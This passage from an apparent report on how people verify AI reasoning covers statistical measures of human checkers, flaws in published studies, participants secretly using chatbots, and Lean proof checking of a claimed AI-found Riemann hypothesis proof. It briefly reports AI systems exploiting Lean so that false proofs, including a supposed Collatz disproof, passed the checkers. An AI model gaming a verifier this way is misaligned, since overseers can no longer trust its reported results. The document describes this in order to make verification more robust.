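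Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings is always a whole number, so they are probably averages. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that the mental demand of raw traces differs significantly from that of the program-written solutions but not from that of the summaries or explanations. If 4.65 is an average, at least 65% of the group must have chosen the maximum of 5, and it is hard to see how an average 1.78 points lower could fail to be significantly different. The ratings clearly favour the simpler texts, but the exact size of the difference is doubtful.

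The researchers also compared the texts as training data by training four small models on each kind. The raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program-written solutions, which people found easiest to follow, produced the least accurate models.

Reasoning did not have to be correct to be useful for training. In a related test, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on right answers with deliberately wrong reasoning. It answered 63.9% of new questions correctly, compared with 52.9% when the training reasoning was correct. Correct reasoning worked better on a different set of questions, so wrong reasoning is not generally an advantage. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the text that trains models. This is similar to having one model solve a problem and another translate the solution.

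Fernandes and colleagues measured workload with all six parts of the NASA-TLX. Average workload was 43.85 out of 100 for people who saw only the answer, 45.19 for those who saw full traces and 45.58 for those who saw summaries, even though people with full traces solved fewer problems.

The studies' different scales do not explain their disagreement. Converted from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 100 scale, the first study's mental demand ratings are 91 for raw traces and 33 for program-written solutions. In the second study, mental demand alone was 73.66 for full traces and 71.42 for answers only. People who saw full traces in that study reported 8.5 points less frustration than people who saw only answers, but 6.6 points more physical demand and 4.9 points more time pressure, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

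Differences between **the tasks** probably explain more. Law school logic questions are hard with or without AI help, so intrinsic load was already high and a long trace had less room to raise the ratings. The questions about dates were easy, so nearly all the work was reading the explanation. Those participants also had to rate each explanation on six statements, which made the explanation difficult to skip. The logic group could ignore most of a trace, and about a third described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers.

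**The comparisons** differ too. The figures 4.65 and 2.31 are for a rambling trace and a text of about two sentences, respectively, while the logic study had nothing as simple as the program-written solutions. In both studies, each person saw only one kind of text, so someone who read only raw traces may have taken them as normal. Having the same people use both forms, on different problems, would remove much of this uncertainty.

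**Self-reports** record the effort people remember making, which may be less than the task needed. Someone who skims a long trace and copies the answer can truthfully report moderate effort and still do badly. Fernandes and colleagues think the harm from full traces appeared in people's overconfidence rather than in how much effort they felt they made. Session times might have revealed more, but they are hard to compare because people shown full traces or summaries had extra questions to answer after each problem. Sessions averaged 43 minutes with answers only, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries.

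Both results could therefore be right. Raw traces feel exhausting to people who have to read them closely, while people with a hard problem to solve may not notice the extra burden or may avoid it by skimming. Neither study tested people who have to read closely while working on a hard problem, as checkers often do.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose two people each check 100 solutions, of which 50 are faulty. Ana rejects 40 of the faulty solutions and 10 of the correct ones, while Ben rejects 46 and 20. Rejecting more of the faulty solutions doesn't by itself make Ben the better checker, because he also rejects twice as many correct ones.

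*Signal detection theory* separates a person's ability to tell faulty solutions from correct ones, called *sensitivity*, from their general readiness to reject, called *bias*. A *hit* is a faulty solution that the person rejects. With *H* as the hit rate and *F* as the false alarm rate, the usual formulas are:

sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias: *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell the two kinds of solution apart. A negative *c* means the person tends to reject solutions, and a positive *c* means they tend to accept them.

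| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| False alarm rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.41 + 0.25 = 1.66 |
| Bias | 0 | −(1.41 − 0.25) ÷ 2 = −0.58 |

Ben catches more faulty solutions than Ana because he rejects more of everything, not because he is better at recognising faults. An employer may want this if a missed error could hurt someone, but could probably get much the same result by telling Ana to reject whenever she is in doubt. Raising either person's sensitivity would take better training, a better display or more time.

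The same calculation works for published results. The rates for Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, 92.1% and 21.1%, give a sensitivity of about 2.2 and a slight tendency to reject (−0.3). These values are rough because they pool all the students.

The formulas can't be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a rejection to each count and one solution to each total, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. This doesn't solve the problem when a test has almost no correct solutions. Each person in Zhou and colleagues' study saw only one correct solution, so an individual's false alarm rate could only be 0% or 100%.

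### How the base rate changes a score

A person's accuracy can change with the base rate (the share of solutions that are faulty) even when their skill stays the same. The table applies Ana's and Ben's hit and false alarm rates to three base rates.

| Share of solutions that are faulty | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Accuracy of someone who rejects everything | Share of Ana's rejections that are justified |
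|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 89% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% | 50% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 62% | 5% | 17% |

The top row matches Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Someone who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored higher in that experiment than even the readers of the interactive graph, who averaged 85.6%. Any format that just made people more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

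A habit of rejecting every explanation would distort the error localization results much less. It doesn't help a person name the faulty step, and a random guess among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. Suspicion alone is therefore unlikely to explain why people did better with the interactive displays than with plain text in that test.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between faulty and correct solutions. They wanted every participant to see all nine types of error, but feared that including nine correct solutions as well, for a total of 18 questions, would tire people. They could instead have given each person five faulty and five correct solutions and spread the nine error types across participants.

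The bottom row, where only 5% of solutions are faulty, is closer to working with a good model. Someone who accepts every solution is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. Ana still catches 80% of the errors, but five out of six of her rejections are mistaken. People who rarely see faulty solutions may also become less ready to reject them, which would lower her hit rate. Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this, so a team should always report the hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate together.

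### Measuring confidence

A reader's confidence is useful if it shows which of their verdicts on solutions need a second look. To measure this, a team can ask readers after each verdict how confident they are, as a percentage, and compare the percentages with whether the verdicts were right.

| Reader | Confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 90% every time | 20 points too high | 0.25 |
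| Emil | 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| Farah | 80% on five verdicts (four right), 60% on the other five (three right) | 0 | 0.20 |

Dina is overconfident. Emil is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help identify which three of his verdicts are wrong. Farah is also calibrated, and her less confident verdicts include two of her three mistakes. A manager with time to recheck five solutions could start with those.

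The *Brier score* combines both qualities. To calculate it, subtract the confidence from 1 for each right verdict and from 0 for each wrong one, square the results and average them. Dina's score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Lower scores are better, and someone who reports 50% confidence every time also gets 0.25.

Fernandes and colleagues calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, for people's confidence in their own answers to the logic questions. The averages were 0.289 with answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces. All three were worse than the 0.25 people would have scored by saying 50% every time. Most of the difference between groups came from overconfidence, which was 19 percentage points with answers only and 27 with full traces. People in all three groups were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the groups did not differ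 significantly in this ability.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire on how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they use AI. Those who rated themselves higher tended to be more overconfident. The correlations were small to moderate, but they are a good reason not to use such a questionnaire to choose checkers.

### When people prefer the worse explanation

Buçinca and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that people's preferences can be misleading. They showed people 24 pictures of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. For half of the pictures, the AI gave four similar meals as examples, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

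In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanations used examples or lists of ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the examples. In another experiment, people made the decision themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw explanations. This time, 63% preferred the lists, and 65% trusted the AI more with the lists.

But people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with lists. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples but only 48% with lists. When it was right, they were correct 78% of the time with examples and 81% with lists, a difference that could be due to chance. Since each question had only two answers, these figures can be converted into hits and false alarms, with a hit now meaning that a person overruled a wrong AI. Sensitivity is about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with lists,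 and bias is about 0.2 and 0.5, so people with lists were less able to tell when the AI was wrong and more inclined to accept its recommendations.

A designer relying on either the prediction test or people's preferences in the real task would not have chosen the examples for the right reason. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check, so they skipped them when they could and trusted the AI. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but short lists and pictures of food are very different from reasoning traces.

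They also found a problem with asking people to think aloud, a common way to study how someone uses a display. Of 11 people who thought aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction test. Talking about an explanation probably made them examine it more closely than they otherwise would have. A team can use this method to learn why readers get stuck, but it should measure performance while readers work silently.

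### Predicting workload with simulated users

Testing people is slow, so Kuo and colleagues tried to forecast workload with language models. Each of 162 people did one of three tasks: writing an email from an attachment, buying things on a website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version of their task, an inherently harder version, and a version with a worse presentation, such as an attachment with no formatting. After each version, they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated these ratings.

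The estimates were best when the model took the role of a person and carried out the task. Their correlation with people's average ratings reached 0.834 in the chatbot task. That figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because it covers all six parts of the questionnaire at once. A model could get a fairly high correlation just by rating office tasks as more mentally than physically demanding, even if it couldn't tell which version was harder.

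The model correctly rated both altered versions as more work than the ordinary one, but it ranked those two in the wrong order in two of the three tasks. On the website, people found poor presentation more of a burden than added difficulty (200.7 against 158.4 out of 600), while the model estimated 150.3 and 184.7. Its estimates did not account for product names appearing only when the user pointed at a picture. The model also reversed the order in the email task, although people's ratings of those two versions were too close to separate reliably.

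This is a serious weakness for anyone choosing how to display reasoning, because that choice is largely about extraneous load. Kuo and colleagues advise caution in comparing designs this way. None of their tasks involved checking an argument. A simulated user could still help a team find obvious faults in a display before people test it.

### A minimum set of measures

A team can learn most of what it needs from five measures, all of which fit on an ordinary web page:

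1. **A verdict on each solution**, from a set in which about half are correct. Report the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, and calculate sensitivity and bias when there are enough solutions of both kinds.
2. **The faulty step**, for every solution the reader rejects. Count missed errors as failures, and state how often a random guess would be right.
3. **Confidence in each verdict**, as a percentage from 50 to 100, to compare with accuracy.
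4. **Time on each solution**, reported as a median so that one long interruption doesn't distort it.
5. **One rating of mental effort after each solution**, compared between displays only for the same readers.

If readers also have to correct or explain the reasoning, the team should add a few questions about how the steps depend on one another.

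## Judging how far a small study reaches

Most experiments on people reading AI reasoning are small, and a team's own pilot will usually be even smaller. Suppose ten colleagues check ten solutions each and catch more errors with a new display. With so few readers or problems, the improvement may be due to chance. It may also not carry over to real use, because the colleagues may differ from the people who will do the checking, the solutions may be shorter and easier than real ones, the errors may be planted, and the model may be out of date.

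Adding readers and problems to a study reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't make the results apply to different people or tasks. A hospital would learn little about how well its pharmacists check a treatment plan from a study of a thousand undergraduates checking school arithmetic.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

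Suppose people really catch 70% of errors with one display and 80% with another. The number of independent judgments needed for each display is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 293

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.75 is the average of the two rates. The 293 includes only judgments of faulty solutions, so if half the solutions are correct, the team needs about 586 judgments for each display.

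Detecting a smaller difference takes far more judgments. A study needs about 62 per display to tell 70% from 90%, but about 1,250 to tell 70% from 75%.

Many studies have far fewer people than this in each group. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, divided 80 people among four kinds of AI support, 20 in each. With 25 independent judgments per display, a study has only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 80%. Any significant difference it does find will be at least about 24 percentage points, more than twice the real one. This is one reason a promising first result often shrinks when someone repeats the study.

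### Seven false alarms

Lim and colleagues describe the false alarm rate with subproblems first (5 of 24 judgments, or 20.8%) as about 2.7 times the rate with plain steps (2 of 26, or 7.7%). The comparison rests on only seven false alarms, so it is weak evidence of a serious drawback.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a split. Imagine scattering seven false alarms at random among the 50 judgments. The probability that exactly two fall on plain steps is the number of ways to choose 2 of the 26 plain-step judgments and 5 of the 24 others, divided by the number of ways to choose 7 of all 50:

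325 × 42,504 ÷ 99,884,400 ≈ 0.138

Adding the probability of the observed split to those of every less likely split (zero, one, six or seven false alarms on plain steps) gives a p-value of about 0.24. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this unusual about one time in four. If one false alarm had fallen on plain steps instead of subproblems, the rates would have been 11.5% for plain steps and 16.7% for subproblems.

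Even 0.24 probably makes the evidence look too strong. The test compares the highest and lowest of six rates, and some pair among six formats is bound to look different. It also assumes two separate groups of people, but the same 50 people supplied both sets of judgments.

This doesn't show that the formats are equally good. The data are consistent with a real false alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 25% for plain steps and from 7% to 42% for subproblems. If the real rates match the observed ones, a study would need about 110 correct solutions in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

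### What a finding of no difference can rule out

Two studies can both report no significant difference and still support very different conclusions. Fernandes and colleagues had almost 190 people in each group, and those who saw summaries scored nearly the same as those who saw only answers. Given the reported averages and spread, summaries could plausibly have had any effect between lowering the average score by about 0.4 of a question out of ten and raising it by about 0.2. This is good evidence that summaries did not help these readers much on these questions.

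Schröppel also found no significant difference in accuracy, but the study had only 37 people in one group and 43 in the other, and each person judged four solutions. Even if all those judgments were independent, self-contained steps could plausibly have made readers anywhere from 16 percentage points less accurate to 4 points more accurate, so an organisation can't tell from this result whether such steps help or harm.

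*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes comprehension as comparable across three ways of displaying several AI solutions to one question, with scores of 82%, 82% and 79%. The study had 108 trials, 36 for each format, with two comprehension questions per trial. Starting from a score of 80%, a drop would have to be between 20 and 30 percentage points for a study this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it, depending on how independent the two answers in a trial are. The scores are therefore consistent with equal comprehension across formats, but also with a difference large enough to matter at work.

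### The same person and the same problem

The calculation of 293 judgments assumes that the judgments are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Several judgments by one person are not independent, because that person's skill at arithmetic or misunderstanding of the instructions will tend to affect all of them.

A common correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *r* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. Suppose 30 people each judge ten faulty solutions with one display. If *r* is only 0.1, their 300 judgments are equivalent to about 158 independent ones (300 ÷ 1.9). Telling 70% from 80% takes 293, so the team would need about 56 people. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each of their 800 participants a single scenario.

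Judgments of the same problem are related too, because some problems are harder than others. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three surveys. In the first survey, all 20 people who answered the first problem got it right, but the success rate was 85% on the second problem and 50% on the fourth, the most complex. A study that used only the first problem would have suggested that people never make mistakes, and recruiting another thousand people would not have corrected that.

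The same formula applies to problems if *m* is the number of people who judge each one. With a correlation of 0.1, ten problems can never provide more information than 100 independent judgments, however many people judge them. A comparison between displays depends less on the choice of problems than a single success rate does, because a hard problem lowers the scores of both groups. But a graph that helps with the bathroom problem may be useless for a question about train timetables, so a team choosing a display for general use has to sample problems as well as people.

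The studies differ a lot in how many problems or solutions they cover. Zhou and colleagues drew each person's ten solutions from a pool of 500, while *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* showed everyone the same five questions. The 24 judgments of faulty plain steps in Lim and colleagues' study cover only six problems.

Levy and colleagues collected 4,000 responses, but from 80 people who all answered the same 50 questions. Their comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 accounts for differences between people but not between questions. It uses about 25 questions per model, so part of the gap between the models could reflect which questions the researchers chose.

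In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 participants each judge an AI's answers to eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. As a sensible compromise, the researchers gave everyone the same four problems, which made the groups easy to compare, and picked the other four at random for each person, which covered more of the exam.

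Palod and colleagues' main conclusion is that arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their study was too small to support it. One group of 25 people saw only the AI's answers and judged them correctly 53.8% of the time. Another group of 25 also saw arguments for and against each answer, and judged correctly 60.4% of the time. The results section gives no significance test. If all of the roughly 200 judgments in each group were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large almost one time in five. Each person made eight judgments, though, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. Showing both sides is a promising idea that deserves a larger test.

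### Who read what

Judging whether a study's readers and material resemble those in real checking requires looking at its design, because statistical tests only account for chance. The table describes the main studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people read AI reasoning.

| Study | Readers | Task | Length of reasoning | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 undergraduates at two US universities | Judge ten school mathematics solutions and find the faulty step | 4 to 7 steps | Planted, of nine types |
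| Lim and colleagues | 50 students at one US university | Judge six versions of one solution and find the faulty step | About 4 steps | Planted, of two types |
| Schröppel | 80 people online | Judge and correct four mathematics answers | Ordinary steps, or a version about three times as long | The model's wrong answers |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Judge four physics solutions | Short solutions | The model's wrong answers |
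| Palod and colleagues | 125 high school graduates online | Judge answers to eight exam problems | None, summaries, explanations or raw traces | The model's wrong answers |
| Sun and colleagues | 68 people online | Accept or reject six factual answers | A few short paragraphs | Planted in the reasoning |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 people online in the US | Solve ten logic questions with AI help | None, summaries or raw traces | The models' wrong answers |
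| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 80 people | Solve ten logic questions with AI help | None, or a written explanation | The AI's wrong answers |
| Levy and colleagues | 80 graduates online | Identify which sentence influenced another, 50 times | Raw traces, up to the sentence in question | None, since the models solved every problem |
| *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* | 100 people online in the US | Rate explanations of five answers | From about two sentences to raw traces | No error-finding task |

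No participants in these studies had to find the faulty step in a raw trace, and none were professionals checking work in their own field. An organisation that wants its lawyers to check long legal reasoning therefore relies on evidence from other people doing easier tasks.

**The readers** are mostly students or people who take online studies for money. Lim and colleagues recruited theirs in courses taught by the lead researcher, and 13 of the 64 who started did not finish. Those who dropped out may have found checking hardest, so those who finished could be better at it than the full group. Levy and colleagues accepted only people with a degree and an approval rating of at least 99% on the recruitment site. These readers are probably more careful than the average user, but they may care less about the result than someone whose job depends on it.

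**Short and easy tasks** make experiments practical. Zhou and colleagues chose solutions of four to seven steps because they feared that longer ones would overburden people. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model answered correctly in all six formats. This made the formats fair to compare but removed many of the problems the model was likely to get wrong, where an organisation most needs checkers.

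Planted errors let researchers know exactly where a solution goes wrong and put the same error into several displays. But a planted error is usually a single fault in an otherwise sound solution, while a real one may start with a misunderstanding that affects every later step, or come with a long and plausible defence. The drawback of real errors is that experts may disagree about where the reasoning first went wrong. A team can use planted errors to compare displays, then use real mistakes from its own records to estimate how many its readers will catch.

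**Outdated models** affect some findings more than others. People in these studies mostly read reasoning from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models make fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so their remaining mistakes are likely to occur in harder and longer work. Findings that depend on the limits of human working memory should still hold for newer models, but the share of errors people catch may change, so a team should measure it again whenever it changes models.

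### Faults in the papers themselves

Several of these papers contain inconsistent numbers, which cast doubt on a conclusion only if it depends on them.

Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (13.12, with a p-value of 0.004) for accuracy, error localization and response time, so that result is unreliable. The separate tests comparing each interactive display with plain text have their own values, and they support the findings on accuracy and error localization. None of them showed a significant difference in response time, so the unreliable overall result is the only evidence of one. The paper also names the model that produced the displays as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one place and "Claude 2.8" in another.

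The introduction to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* mentions 125 participants in five groups, while the abstract and methods describe 100 in four. The larger number may be left over from an earlier draft, or there may have been a fifth group whose ratings the paper omits. For frustration, the text gives a test statistic of 176.5 and the table gives 102.5, both with the same p-value, so at least one is wrong.

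Palod and colleagues' mistake affects one of their conclusions. They write that, compared with seeing the answer alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones only when they saw arguments on both sides. Their own table shows the same for summaries. People who saw summaries accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for answers alone. The same is true of raw traces, though the difference for wrong answers is only 0.2 percentage points. The paper also gives two slightly different values for the share of right answers that people accepted, such as 75.0% and 76.0% for raw traces.

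Anyone can find faults like these without statistical training. It takes a few minutes to compare the number of participants in the abstract, methods and tables, and to convert the important percentages back into counts.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Despite their faults, these studies are unusual in testing explanations on people at all. For their review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254, of which 128, or 0.7%, included a human study. A keyword search will have missed some human studies, and not every explainable AI paper proposes an explanation for people to read, but the share would still be small if the true number were several times higher.

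Research on reasoning formats shows the same pattern. Lim and colleagues list 25 ways to get a model to reason, from step-by-step prompting to searching a tree of possible solutions. Their developers judged these methods mainly by whether the model's answers were right. A few also measured which outputs people preferred, but not whether people could check the reasoning.

When language researchers use human judges, their studies are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that typical studies based on human ratings have too little statistical power to detect the small differences between models that researchers often look for. Other researchers also struggle to repeat such studies. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to select past human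 evaluations to reproduce. Only 13% of the papers examined were practical to reproduce and had enough information available, and all but one of the experiments selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth reproducing.

### Participants who ask an AI

Some of the "human" answers in online studies may now come from AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Summarising is an obvious job for a chatbot, so the share may be lower when people only click a verdict. It may also have risen since then, because chatbots have become far more capable and common.

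Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, no longer protect much against AI respondents. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of them.

Chatbot use by participants is especially damaging in a study of how well people check AI. A participant who pastes the problem into a chatbot will appear to be an excellent checker with any display, which raises scores on every display and hides real differences between them. Schröppel tried to prevent this by detecting when people copied text and warning them the first time. The study still had to exclude 36 people who copied text at least twice and 25 who failed attention checks, which left 80 participants. Copying text doesn't prove that someone cheated, and a person with a second device can use a chatbot without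 copying anything.

Supervised sessions avoid most of this risk. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiment in a classroom, and an organisation can run a supervised pilot with its own staff. If staff will have a chatbot in their real work, the pilot should include it openly and record how they use it.

### When a small study is enough

Small studies can detect large effects. About 14 independent judgments per group are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 95% one. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, all 12 mathematicians rejected all three clearly flawed proofs, while students accepted them about half the time, a gap that luck cannot plausibly explain. But three proofs are a small sample of all possible flawed proofs, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how often experts miss errors than of their advantage over students on this task. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects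 they detect, so a large effect is more believable if there was a good reason to expect it.

Early design work often needs only a handful of people, because it aims to find problems rather than measure how common they are. If a confusing button would trouble 30% of readers, there is an 83% chance that it will trouble at least one of five testers (1 − 0.7⁵). For a problem that affects only 5% of readers, the chance is 23%. Small studies can also suggest why something happens. Buçinca and colleagues asked a few people to think aloud after larger experiments had shown that ratings and performance did not match, so the small study only had to help explain the mismatch.

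**Preregistration** makes a study of any size more trustworthy. Researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data, so they cannot pick the analysis that gives the result they want. Fernandes and colleagues predicted that reasoning traces would improve people's scores, and readers can see that the prediction failed. Zhou and colleagues excluded four of their 129 participants after plotting how long everyone had taken. This probably made little difference, but an exclusion rule set beforehand would have removed the doubt. Preregistration does not increase a study's power or make its participants more representative.

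Calculating statistical power beforehand is also useful, if the calculation matches the comparison being made. Sun and colleagues calculated that 48 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 68. Everyone saw both confident and unsure reasoning, so each person served as their own comparison. But to test when to show the reasoning, they compared separate groups of only 22 or 23 people, so that test had much less power.

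A team with few checkers can use the same approach by having each person work with both displays. For example, 12 people could each judge 25 faulty and 25 correct solutions with one display, then the same numbers of new solutions with the other. Half would start with each display, and each solution would appear in both displays, but never twice for the same person. This gives 300 judgments of faulty solutions per display. Because each person uses both displays, a skilled checker raises the scores of both.

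Checking 100 solutions would take each person less than two hours at about a minute per solution, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Checking 100 traces of 7,500 words would take each person 100 hours, at an hour per trace. Most organisations that check long traces will have to settle for a test that can detect only large differences, and keep counting errors once the real work begins.

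## Handing part of the checking to machines

A person can check a 7,500-word trace lightly in about an hour, but some AI reasoning is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, but no paper, as Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

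According to the note, the written version was over 250,000 pages long and would be "obviously inappropriate" to post. Three days later, Alpöge said the number was a joke. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary.

The Lean community confirmed the proof in a day. Reading 60,000 pages once would take a person about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, at 400 words a page and the average reading speed of 238 words a minute.

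### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that the mathematician David Hilbert proposed about a century ago, which is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom, which needs no proof, or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B".

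Part of the bathroom solution might look like this:

1. The floor is 20 half-foot tiles long.
2. If the floor is 20 half-foot tiles long, then it is 10 feet long.
3. The floor is 10 feet long.

The program accepts line 3 because lines 1 and 2 have the right form, and it doesn't use the meaning of "tile". If line 3 gave the length as 12 feet, no pair of earlier lines would produce it, and the program would reject the proof. Line 1 comes from the question, and line 2 needs its own proof from the rules of arithmetic. Lean's rules are more complicated than Hilbert's, but a fairly small program called the *kernel* applies them in the same mechanical way.

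Checking a proof with a proof assistant's kernel relieves people of the work that long arguments make hardest. Human readers can forget where a number came from or supply a missing step without noticing, but the kernel makes neither error. The result also doesn't depend on whether the model wrote down the reasoning that led it to the proof, because the kernel checks only the proof itself.

People still have to make sure the program checked the right thing. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its large shared mathematics library, Mathlib, answers all four.

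| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same export file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | They wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem |
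| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The export file was 61.6 gigabytes. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), one independent checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes to go through it, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on his university's servers, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

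The fourth question matters because checkers are software and can have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, describe a summer in which AI systems found several ways to get Lean to accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Independent checkers, including nanoda, also missed the errors. Agreement among several checkers is therefore less reliable than it seems if they share a weakness.

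Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. A fault in con-leche could have let a bad proof through only if Lean's kernel and all the other checkers had also accepted it. That matters because Claude wrote con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026), so a model may appear to be checking its own work.

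### What people still have to read

Suppose a model misreads 20 tiles as 24 and writes a valid formal proof that the floor is 12 feet long. Any proof checker will accept the proof, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question and read the definitions the statement uses.

A formal statement can be far from the theorem it is meant to express, as a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) shows. Someone had posted Lean code as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it apparently compiled. A reply pointed out that the code only stated a proposition and never proved it. The proposition was also wrong, because it claimed that certain numbers on the critical line were zeros of the zeta function, whereas the hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros lie on that line. The code also assumed the hard parts as axioms.

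Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so the last fault is easy to catch. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends checking that list and searching for shortcuts such as "sorry", a Lean keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved. A wrong statement is harder to catch because it produces no warning.

Definitions can be wrong even when everyone is careful. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had assumed that a solid has no holes, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to settle on a definition that excluded the exceptions.

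Mistakes of this kind seem to be common when AI translates mathematics into Lean. *Prove2Me* (2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics, though this figure is approximate because the audit relied on an automated judge. In December, Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) reported on Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use their AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems. News reports counted 2,616 as solved, but the site had already classified many of the machine-accepted proofs as answers to the wrong question.

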